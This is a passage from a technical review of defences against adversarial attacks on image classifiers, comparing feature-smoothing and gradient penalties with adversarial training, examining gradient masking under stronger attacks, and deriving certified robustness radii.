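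None of the six models uses adversarial training, the best-established defence, so the experiments show what smoothing adds to an undefended network but not how it compares with adversarial training.

### Smoothing added to adversarial training

Liu and JaJa made the reverse comparison in 2018, starting with adversarially trained networks and adding their pairing penalty, which pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards that of the original. On MNIST, clean accuracy rose from 98.7% to 99.0%, and accuracy under five steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3 rose from 92.9% to 96.0%.

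The table shows the results for the smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255.

| Test | Adversarial training | With pairing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 49.9% | 52.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 39.7% | 44.3% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 38.6% | 43.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 100 steps | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| PGD images made for another copy, 200 steps | 56.5% | 56.3% |

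The penalty raised accuracy under the longest attack by about five points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. Its advantage doubled as the attack went from 5 steps to 200, so it was not just an effect of stopping PGD early. In a network with three times as many filters, robust accuracy rose by 3.0 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.8. The penalty made almost no difference to either network's accuracy on adversarial images made for a separately trained copy of the same network.

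Their paper's title claims better standard accuracy as well as better robustness. On CIFAR-10, the improvement in clean accuracy came not from the penalty but from an attention module that gives more weight to relevant positions in the last feature map. Clean accuracy was 82.4% with the module alone and 81.2% with both the module and the penalty. With both, accuracy under 200 steps of PGD was 44.5%.

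A more recent experiment used stronger attacks but a penalty on the output. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, reduce a network's logits to a single number:

f(x) = log( Σ exp(zₖ) over all wrong classes k ) − z_y

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. The logarithm is a smooth substitute for the highest wrong logit, so f is roughly the amount by which the best wrong answer beats the correct one. Their penalty is

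average over images of ( Δf(x) + s(x)·∇f(x) − m )²

Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f and measures how sharply the gradient ∇f changes. The score vector s points in the direction that most quickly makes an image more typical of the training data, and m is the batch average of the first two terms. The penalty therefore targets sensitivity to changes that make an image look more or less like the training data. Like any output penalty, it does not directly limit how far intermediate features move. Kozyra and Reinert suggest that f could instead be computed from learned features, but leave the best choice open.

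One study took the score from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and added the penalty to five versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The versions were PGD training, TRADES, MART (which gives extra weight to misclassified images), and both TRADES and MART with small attacks on the network's weights during training. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy by 6.32 points on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.49 points.

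The average gain of 6.32 points combines results from two attacks. The mean gain was 7.0 points under AutoAttack and 5.6 under SPSA, which estimates gradients from a network's outputs. The gain was smallest for TRADES with weight attacks, at 2.15 points averaged over AutoAttack and SPSA, and its confidence interval included zero.

All these networks were trained on unmodified images. In practice, most training programs randomly flip and shift images, which effectively provides more data. Kozyra and Reinert repeated the TRADES experiment with and without this augmentation. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

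| Augmentation | TRADES | TRADES with TASER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% / 22.0% | 65.9% / 29.4% |
| Random flips | 72.3% / 28.7% | 65.4% / 30.0% |
| Random flips and shifts | 74.1% / 34.4% | 61.9% / 25.7% |

With full augmentation, the penalty lowers clean accuracy by 12.2 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points. TRADES with full augmentation and no penalty also has higher clean and robust accuracy than any of the study's networks trained with the penalty. The best of those under AutoAttack, MART with weight attacks, reached 31.2% robust accuracy and 66.1% clean accuracy. On this evidence, the penalty partly makes up for missing augmentation but is a poor substitute for it.

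Kozyra and Reinert suggest the score is wrong for augmented images because the diffusion model stays the same while the images change. They did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, the problem may not affect penalties that use no model of the data, such as pairing or the hinge.

### Penalising the gradient of the loss

The best results for smoothing without adversarial training come from a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalise ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels, on unaltered images:

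0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The formula uses ε = 4/255, and σ = 0.225 adjusts for the scale of the network's input pixels. If both weights were 1 instead of 0.8 and 1.2, the formula would be the first-order estimate of the loss after the worst attack.

The sum of absolute values suits ℓ∞ attacks better than a Euclidean penalty. A Euclidean penalty is the same for a faint signal spread over 100 pixels, with a weight of 0.1 on each, as for one strong pixel with a weight of 1. The sum of absolute values is 10 for the spread-out signal and 1 for the strong pixel, so it discourages the signals that an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse most easily.

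Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used ImageNet and a Swin transformer, a modern network that processes an image in small windows. They started from one already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The results under AutoAttack were as follows.

| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
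| Adversarial training, 3 PGD steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at the largest budget, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. Each training step with the penalty took about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary step, or 63% as long as an adversarial one.

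Earlier researchers found gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets, and the activation function seems to be a main reason. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained separate versions of ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with ReLU and with two smooth functions of similar shape, GELU and SiLU. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

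| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% / 6.8% | 59.5% / 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% / 30.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% / 30.6% | 60.6% / 33.4% |

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. Lowering a gradient penalty requires predicting how a small change in the weights will change the gradient, and ReLU's jumps can make that change unpredictable. A smooth activation removes the jumps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse even with a smooth activation if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes.

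Training with a Jacobian penalty on intermediate features also requires differentiating a gradient, so it could fail in the same way in ReLU networks. The hinge penalty may be less affected, because it compares the embeddings of two images. Khan and colleagues used only ReLU activations in their networks.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to make the gradients of its logits for likely classes follow the edges in the image, without directly penalising the size of those gradients. The network had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so constraining where a network is sensitive can make it considerably more robust, even without a direct constraint on how sensitive it is.

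### Which of these figures can be compared?

In the next table, each arrow points from the result without a method to the result with it. All perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Method and data | Attack and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, prototype head, MNIST (Khan and colleagues) | PGD, 40 steps, 0.20 | 97.8% → 98.1% | about 0% → 53% | no other row |
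| Pairing added to adversarial training, MNIST (Liu and JaJa) | PGD, 5 steps, 0.30 | 98.7% → 99.0% | 92.9% → 96.0% | no other row |
| Pairing added to adversarial training, CIFAR-10 (Liu and JaJa) | PGD, 200 steps, 8/255 | 80.8% → 79.5% | 38.6% → 43.7% | no other row |
| TASER added to TRADES, full augmentation, CIFAR-10 (Kozyra and Reinert) | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 74.1% → 61.9% | 34.4% → 25.7% | no other row |
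| Gradient penalty, Swin, ImageNet (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 84.2% → 77.8% | 0% → 51.6% | next row |
| Adversarial training, Swin, ImageNet (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 84.2% → 77.2% | 0% → 56.1% | previous row |

Only the two ImageNet rows share a dataset, network, attack and budget. The two CIFAR-10 rows share a budget but use different networks and attacks, and AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD. The results for Laplacian networks and for stickers on traffic signs involve other budgets and kinds of attack.

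The MNIST rows can still be roughly compared. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy at a budget of 0.30, while the smoothed prototype model kept 53% at the smaller budget of 0.20. Adversarial training is far ahead on the evidence so far, though a larger or better-tuned smoothed network might do better.

The strongest public ImageNet model that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list is a larger Swin transformer with adversarial training. It has 78.5% clean accuracy and 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They described its training method as the state of the art in 2024, so the best models today do at least this well. The same design with ordinary training has 86.1% clean accuracy, so even the strongest defence in their comparison lowers clean accuracy by more than seven points.

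Khan and colleagues report that the original 2019 TRADES network had 84.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The TRADES networks in the TASER experiments started from much lower accuracy. The attacks differ, but Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that they have not yet shown a gain with stronger training methods.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Most of these defences lower clean accuracy on photographs. The drop could be due to the images themselves, in which case no training method could prevent it, or to shortcomings in current training methods.

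Tsipras and colleagues proved that a robust classifier must lose some clean accuracy in a problem where the most predictive signal is faint enough for the attacker to reverse. The proof depends on the attack budget. In the two-signal problem, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can turn an image of one class into an image of the other. If the budget is below 0.1, the attacker cannot bring x₂ to zero, and a classifier that predicts the class from the sign of x₂ has 100% clean and robust accuracy.

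The same reasoning applies whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that every possible picture of a cat is at least 2r away from every possible picture of a truck. Let a(x) be the distance from image x to the nearest cat, b(x) the distance to the nearest truck, and

f(x) = ( b(x) − a(x) ) / 2r

If an attacker moves the image by a distance t, each of the two distances changes by at most t, so f changes by at most t/r. The Lipschitz constant of f is therefore at most 1/r. For a cat, a is 0 and b is at least 2r, so f is at least 1, and the attacker must move the image by at least r to bring f down to zero. So f labels every image correctly, resists every change smaller than r, and is smooth.

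Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues made this argument in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured distances in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other standard collections, and found that images of different classes were generally more than twice the usual attack budget apart. They concluded that the trade-off comes from how people train networks rather than from the data. These collections contain only a sample of all possible images, though, and images of different classes outside them might lie closer together. People recognise most objects accurately and are not misled by such small changes, which also suggests that an accurate and robust classifier is possible.

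Computing f would require knowledge of every possible cat and truck, so a robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the available images.

### How much data robust features need

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem that is easy to learn but practically impossible to learn robustly. Each input has several large coordinates, each randomly set to +1 or −1, and one small coordinate. A fixed table assigns a label to each combination of large coordinates, with no pattern for predicting one entry from another. The small coordinate has the same sign as the label.

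A classifier that uses the sign of the small coordinate is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero. A classifier that has learned the whole table is just as accurate and also robust, but it can only learn the table one entry at a time.

Their construction uses 22 large coordinates for 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The table has 2²² entries, or about 4.2 million, and the training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. A robust classifier has to guess on all other combinations, so its accuracy is at most 50.6% on average. A smoothing penalty strong enough to stop a network from using the small coordinate would lower its clean accuracy from 100% to about that level, and the network would gain almost nothing.

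Prach and Lampert also proved that enough data always solves the problem if a robust classifier exists, but their guarantee requires an impractical number of examples. For images with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and a classifier that can resist ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, it requires 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. Real images have far more structure than a random table, so experiments have to determine how much data they need.

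Their experiments use networks that are smooth by construction, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the correct logit leads the others by enough, they can prove that no attack within a given budget succeeds. They call the share of test images that pass this check certified robust accuracy. The budget is an ℓ₂ length of 36/255, or about 0.14. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an ℓ₂ length of up to 1.74, about twelve times as much, so you can't compare these figures with the PGD and AutoAttack results.

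Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, training longer on the smaller ones to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the training data raised certified robust accuracy by about five points. More computation without more data helped much less.

With suitable settings, the networks were flexible enough to fit the training images almost perfectly and robustly, but they did much worse on test images. One design reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one training loss and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another. Prach and Lampert conclude that the main problem with robust networks is their failure to generalise from their training images.

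They then looked for faint but useful signals like those in their constructed problem. Principal component analysis describes each image as a weighted mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the dataset. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 such patterns.

| Patterns kept | Share of the variation | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% |
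| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |

A network can classify 39% of the test images correctly using the faintest third of the patterns, which make up 0.02% of the variation. Using the 16 strongest patterns, which make up most of the variation, it classifies only 43% correctly. When Prach and Lampert combined patterns 1–16 with patterns 513–3,072, an ordinary network had 86% accuracy, while the smooth network had 35% certified robust accuracy.

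A network has to amplify such faint patterns to use them, and a feature-smoothing penalty discourages this amplification. CIFAR-10 therefore contains the kind of brittle signals that the defence is meant to suppress. The same experiment shows why removing them can reduce accuracy, since the strong patterns that remain may not carry enough information for a network to learn the classes.

The results of Khan and colleagues follow the same order. They trained networks on 48,000 images for MNIST, 40,000 for CIFAR-10 and about 7,600 for Imagenette, and smoothing reduced clean accuracy more when the training set was smaller. The three datasets also differ in image size, subject matter and speed of convergence, so the amount of training data may not be the cause. Training networks with the hinge penalty on subsets of CIFAR-10 would test this more directly.

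### When test images differ from training images

Clean accuracy usually means accuracy on images from the same source as the training images. This favours brittle features, which work well on those images but may fail on images from other sources. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, using five collections of medical images, including tissue samples, X-rays and CT scans. They compared ordinary training with TRADES and did not test a smoothing penalty.

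They report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, because some diagnoses are much rarer than others. The changed images are versions of the test images with noise, blur, altered contrast and other distortions. The table shows two of the five collections.

| Collection | Test images | Ordinary training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| PathMNIST | distorted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
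| OctMNIST | original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| OctMNIST | distorted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

TRADES lowered accuracy on the original images by 2 to 12 points across all five datasets. It improved results on the distorted images in all but the pneumonia chest X-ray dataset. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the TRADES networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the ordinary networks kept almost none.

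Mouton and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on original images to the loss of useful brittle features. To show that such features exist, they repeated the wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. The network trained on the wrong labels reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%. However, they chose the wrong labels at random, so traces of robust features may have contributed to this result. Adversarial training also makes learning harder in other ways, so the missing features may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

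If all of a hospital's images come from the same scanner as the training data, ordinary training is more accurate. If the equipment or image quality varies, TRADES may be better even when nobody attacks the system. Mouton and colleagues did not train on distorted images, and doing so might reduce TRADES's advantage.

Smoothing penalties can also improve accuracy on distorted images, and at low strength they need not reduce clean accuracy. In separate experiments without adversarial training, Kozyra and Reinert penalised the Jacobian of the logits on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 89.3% to 92.0%, and accuracy on distorted images rose from 73.4% to 81.4%. With the TASER penalty, clean accuracy was 92.2% and accuracy on distorted images was 81.8%. They chose each penalty weight for its accuracy on clean validation images, which favours weights that do not lower clean accuracy, and they did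 not attack these networks. When they added TASER to ordinary training in their attack experiments, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 10.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 70.9%.

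## Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

Some of the gains survive, but stronger attacks have almost eliminated several published ones. PGD needs a gradient that leads towards an adversarial example, and smoothing penalties change gradients. A penalty can therefore raise measured robust accuracy either by making the network robust or by making PGD fail on a network that is still vulnerable, which is called gradient masking.

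### How smoothing can mask gradients

A penalty applied at the training images may flatten the network only near them. For example, suppose an attacker can move an image along a line by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the margin is the correct logit minus the largest incorrect one. The margin could stay at 1 until the image has moved 0.02 in the positive direction, then fall steeply to zero at 0.04 and be negative beyond that.

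The gradient is zero at the unaltered image, so FGSM doesn't move it. PGD with one random start succeeds only if it starts beyond 0.02, which happens 40% of the time. With ten independent starts, PGD fails only 0.6% of the time. The network is equally vulnerable in all three tests, but FGSM would count the image as robust.

The scale of the logits can also stall an attack. Suppose an image in a two-class problem has a margin of 5. Multiplying all the network's logits by a positive constant changes no predictions, and the same adversarial examples still work. But the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which does change. The last column gives the size of this gradient for a pixel that changed the margin by 1 per unit of brightness before the scaling.

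| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Probability of the wrong class | Size of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 100 | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶, stored as 0 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still work with the tiny values in the third row, although rounding may distort them. The value in the last row is too small for the 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses, so PGD has no direction to follow. Shrinking the logits, as in the first row, does not cause this problem. A penalty that shrinks the embedding can still cause it if the head's weights grow by more than enough to compensate.

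Croce and Hein found this effect in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. The network's gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run with the cross-entropy loss. Under the full AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 40.2%. Atzmon and colleagues had already reported a similar figure, 43.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD a much more accurate test of robustness, and researchers can run this check without retraining the network.

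### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks whose predictions involve no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. They also ran nine tests on six networks that make random choices when classifying an image, and accuracy was lower than reported in all nine.

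One of the largest drops was for a defence that acts on intermediate features, proposed in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa et al., 2019). For each image, an attacker can reach a set of outputs within the budget, and the attack is easier if the sets for images of different classes overlap. The defence's training loss pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart, which is meant to keep the sets from overlapping.

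This is meant to increase the embedding radius, but it does not directly limit how far an attacker can move the features. Scaling up all the features would therefore separate the classes without making the network more robust.

The re-tests also included two penalties that encourage a smoother loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised its curvature, and Qin and colleagues penalised its departure from a straight-line approximation near each training image. The table compares these defences with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

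| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Straight-line penalty (Qin and colleagues) | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Curvature penalty (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Hidden-space restriction (Mustafa and colleagues) | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |

Smoothing the loss can therefore produce robustness that survives AutoAttack. Qin and colleagues' network was the one exception among the 49, and they had already tested it thoroughly, using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

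The separate results for the hidden-space restriction show where the original test fell short. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 33.9% accuracy, slightly more than the reported figure. The three gradient-based attacks left 8.2%, 1.1% and 0.7%, so the network's gradients were still useful to an attacker with a good step size and loss. Adding only Square Attack to the original test would have made the defence appear sound.

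### What happened to logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to produce similar logits for an image and its attacked copy, is the closest relative of the embedding penalty that Liu and JaJa used. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, presented it as the state of the art on ImageNet and reported 27.9% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training. The attacker had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

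Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When the attack only had to cause any wrong prediction, accuracy was 0.1%.

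Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface for the paired network than for an undefended one. PGD took more steps on the paired network but ended at about the same accuracy, close to zero. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The re-test therefore doesn't directly disprove the 27.9% figure.

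Engstrom and colleagues also identified two weaknesses in the training method. Its classification loss used clean images instead of attacked ones, and its training attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss as far as possible. Liu and JaJa applied the classification loss to attacked images and used PGD to raise that loss, so neither criticism applies to their version. This may help explain why their gain remained after 200 steps of PGD.

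Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the wider family of methods Kannan's team proposed. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of randomly paired, unaltered images similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither needs attacked images, so both take much less computation than adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST test images at a budget of 0.3. SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

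| Training | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same from 10,000 starts | SPSA, one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

The two methods that need little compute lost almost all their apparent robustness under stronger attacks. The loss surfaces of these networks had many local maxima, where PGD stops because every small step lowers the loss. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. SPSA from a single start also missed most of these adversarial examples, because an estimated gradient leads to the same local maxima as an exact one.

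Adversarial logit pairing held up much better on MNIST, where it did about as well as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, the strongest attack lowered the method's accuracy from 23.6% to 10.7%, which was still 3.4 points above the better of two adversarially trained networks.

The results were less favourable on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where Mosbach and colleagues tested another network that Kannan's team had released. Under default PGD, its accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 25.5% for an adversarially trained network. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy fell to 3.6%, while the adversarially trained network kept 16.3%, so the ranking under the weaker attack was wrong. Where pairing still showed an advantage, Mosbach and colleagues left open whether it came from real robustness or from a loss surface that their attack had not fully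 searched.

### Attacking through the intermediate layers

Each of these attacks raised a loss computed from the network's final output. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, and since this defence puts a penalty on intermediate features, it makes sense to attack those features too.

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, designed such an attack:

1. Freeze the defended network and attach a small classifier to each block of layers. The classifier averages each feature map over all positions and applies one linear layer. Train these classifiers on ordinary images.
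2. Choose a block and combine its logits with the network's final logits. Divide each set by its own margin first, so that neither can stall the attack by being very large.
3. Run PGD on the combined loss. When the block's own classifier gives a wrong label, continue with the final logits alone.
4. Give the resulting image to the original network, and count a success only if its final label is wrong.

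In a preliminary experiment, Yu and colleagues attacked one block at a time in seven defended networks, including the one by Mustafa and colleagues. Images made to fool an early block's classifier often fooled the whole network, even though these networks had been reported to resist PGD. Yu and colleagues concluded that a flat loss around an image does not necessarily mean that the features inside the network are flat.

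The second-to-last block was the most useful target in most networks. In the network with the hidden-space restriction, it was the sixth block from the end, so an attack on only the second-to-last block would have been weaker. Yu and colleagues report that the complete method was stronger than AutoAttack across the defences they tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The result favours penalising features over penalising the output alone, because the output can stay nearly constant while the features still change sharply. But attackers can also use it to get around an embedding penalty that keeps features smooth only near the training images. They can train a new classifier on the embedding, which can supply a useful gradient even when the original head's loss is nearly constant.

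### The evaluation error that Khan and colleagues disclosed

In preliminary experiments with a requested bound of 1, Khan and colleagues mistakenly used an attack that optimised the whole training loss, including the smoothing penalty, instead of only the classification loss. This made the network appear much more robust than it was, and they warn other researchers about this mistake.

The classifier doesn't use the penalty to choose a label, so an attacker gains nothing by optimising it. Optimising it can also make PGD change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose the classification loss has a gradient of 0.007 at one pixel, a typical size when the network is confident, and the weighted penalty has a gradient of −0.05. The sum is −0.043, so PGD darkens the pixel, although brightening it would raise the classification loss. Raju and Lipasti's adaptive attack on BlurNet, which deliberately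 included the feature-map penalty, has the same weakness.

In their final experiments, Khan and colleagues attacked only the classification loss, using cross-entropy for the linear and SVM heads and the prototype head's own training loss for that head. In its standard form, the latter depends on

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where d⁺ is the distance from the embedding to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Multiplying the whole embedding by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so very large or small embeddings are unlikely to stall the attack. Local maxima and flat regions still could.

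The final PGD tests used one random start, with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the photographs. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.20, the step size was 0.0125. The default attack that overstated the robustness of logit squeezing was similar, with 40 steps of size 0.01 from one start. The final tests are therefore too weak to rule out gradient masking by the hinge penalty, though they don't show that it occurs. The smoothed prototype model's 53% accuracy is an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it considerably.

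On MNIST, smoothing also roughly doubled the change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed, which makes masking a less likely explanation. On CIFAR-10, smoothing helped the prototype head under PGD but not under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The two attacks measure changes in different norms, which could explain the difference, but it could also arise if PGD stalls more often on the smoothed network. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack would be a stronger test and leave it to future work.

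### What makes a robust-accuracy figure credible?

A gradient-free attack can reveal gradient masking. It should not do better than a well-run attack that uses the gradient, so if it does, the gradient is misleading. Failure to do better is little evidence that masking is absent, as the hidden-space restriction and logit squeezing both show, so researchers also need to try several random starts and search over step sizes.

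Raising the budget is a way to test the attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most 10%. An attack that leaves accuracy at 60% with that budget has missed adversarial examples that certainly exist. Khan and colleagues stopped at 0.40 on MNIST, where the smoothed prototype model still had 43% accuracy under FGSM. That figure is weak evidence because FGSM takes only one step. Their results do pass a simpler check, since PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at a budget of 0.20.

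Tests of a feature-smoothing defence should also include an attack on the features its penalty smooths. If the penalty smooths an embedding, the attacker can search for the allowed change to the image that moves the embedding furthest, or for one that moves it towards embeddings of another class.

The table applies these checks to two smoothing papers from 2026.

| Check | Khan and colleagues | Kozyra and Reinert |
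|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free attack | no | yes, Square Attack and SPSA |
| Several starts or targets | no, one random start | yes, nine target classes in two of AutoAttack's four parts |
| Budgets large enough to force accuracy down | partly, up to 0.40 on MNIST and 0.067 on photographs | no, only 8/255 |
| Attack on what the penalty smooths | prototype head only | yes, the logit margin |

Neither paper passes every check. The prototype head gets partial credit in the last row because its loss consists of distances in the penalised embedding. Kozyra and Reinert come closer, but their TASER penalty acts on the output, and its gain became a loss under full data augmentation. They also caution that their average over AutoAttack and SPSA doesn't measure accuracy against an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image. Such an attacker would do at least as well as the stronger of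 the two.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested their 2024 penalty on the loss gradient with AutoAttack, so their 51.6% on ImageNet is better supported than the MNIST figure for the hinge. Khan and colleagues could run the same test on their prototype model by treating the negative distance to each prototype as that class's logit.

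## How is a smoothness bound chosen, and what does it guarantee?

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so surviving a list of attacks does not prove that a network is robust. A limit on how far the embedding can move would prove it, provided the limit holds. Feature-smoothing penalties only encourage such a limit, so the bound a designer sets in the penalty guarantees nothing by itself.

### From the embedding back to the image

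Khan and colleagues base their hinge penalty on a short theorem. Let x be an image and φ(x) its embedding, and suppose that two conditions hold:

- The head returns the same class for every embedding within a distance r of φ(x).
- The network stretches distances from x by at most L, so ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂ for every other image x′.

If the feature extractor φ has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ₂ norm, and the head returns the same class for every embedding within r of φ(x), then the complete classifier returns the same class for every image within r/L of x. This is because the embedding of any image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ r/L lies at most L × r/L = r from φ(x), so the head does not change its decision. Yang and colleagues also divide r by L for linear heads, but the argument works for any head with a known radius.

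For a prototype head, r depends on d⁺ and d⁻, the distances from the embedding to the nearest correct and the nearest wrong prototype. If the embedding moves by m, d⁺ grows by at most m and d⁻ shrinks by at most m. The class can change only when d⁺ + m reaches d⁻ − m, which gives

r = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

Suppose the embedding is at distance d⁻ = 0.50 from the nearest wrong prototype and d⁺ = 0.30 from the correct one. Then r is 0.10. If L is 0.5, no change to the image with an ℓ₂ length below 0.10/0.5 = 0.2 can alter the predicted class. This radius differs from image to image, and a misclassified image has no such radius because its d⁻ is smaller than its d⁺.

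The formula can underestimate the guaranteed radius. When the head uses Euclidean distances, the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes is (d⁻² − d⁺²)/2D, where D is the distance between the prototypes. If D is 0.80, the embedding lies on the line between them and the exact distance is also 0.10. If D is 0.40, the exact distance is 0.20, and the guaranteed ℓ₂ radius doubles to 0.4 without any change to the network, as long as the boundary with any other prototype is no closer.

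A linear head also has a radius, which is the gap between two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, so the theorem applies equally to the linear, SVM and prototype heads. It does not predict which of them will have the largest r, so the SVM head's smaller gain from smoothing does not contradict it.

### Converting the radius to another norm

The radius of 0.2 is a Euclidean (ℓ₂) length, but FGSM and PGD usually work within an ℓ∞ budget. In an image with d pixel values, an ℓ∞ change of ε can have an ℓ₂ length of up to ε√d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √d is 28, and a radius of 0.2 covers every ℓ∞ change up to 0.2/28, or about 0.007. This is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

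A guarantee against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20 would need an r/L of 5.6. The smoothed prototype model kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at that budget. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against a budget of 8/255 needs an r/L of 1.74.

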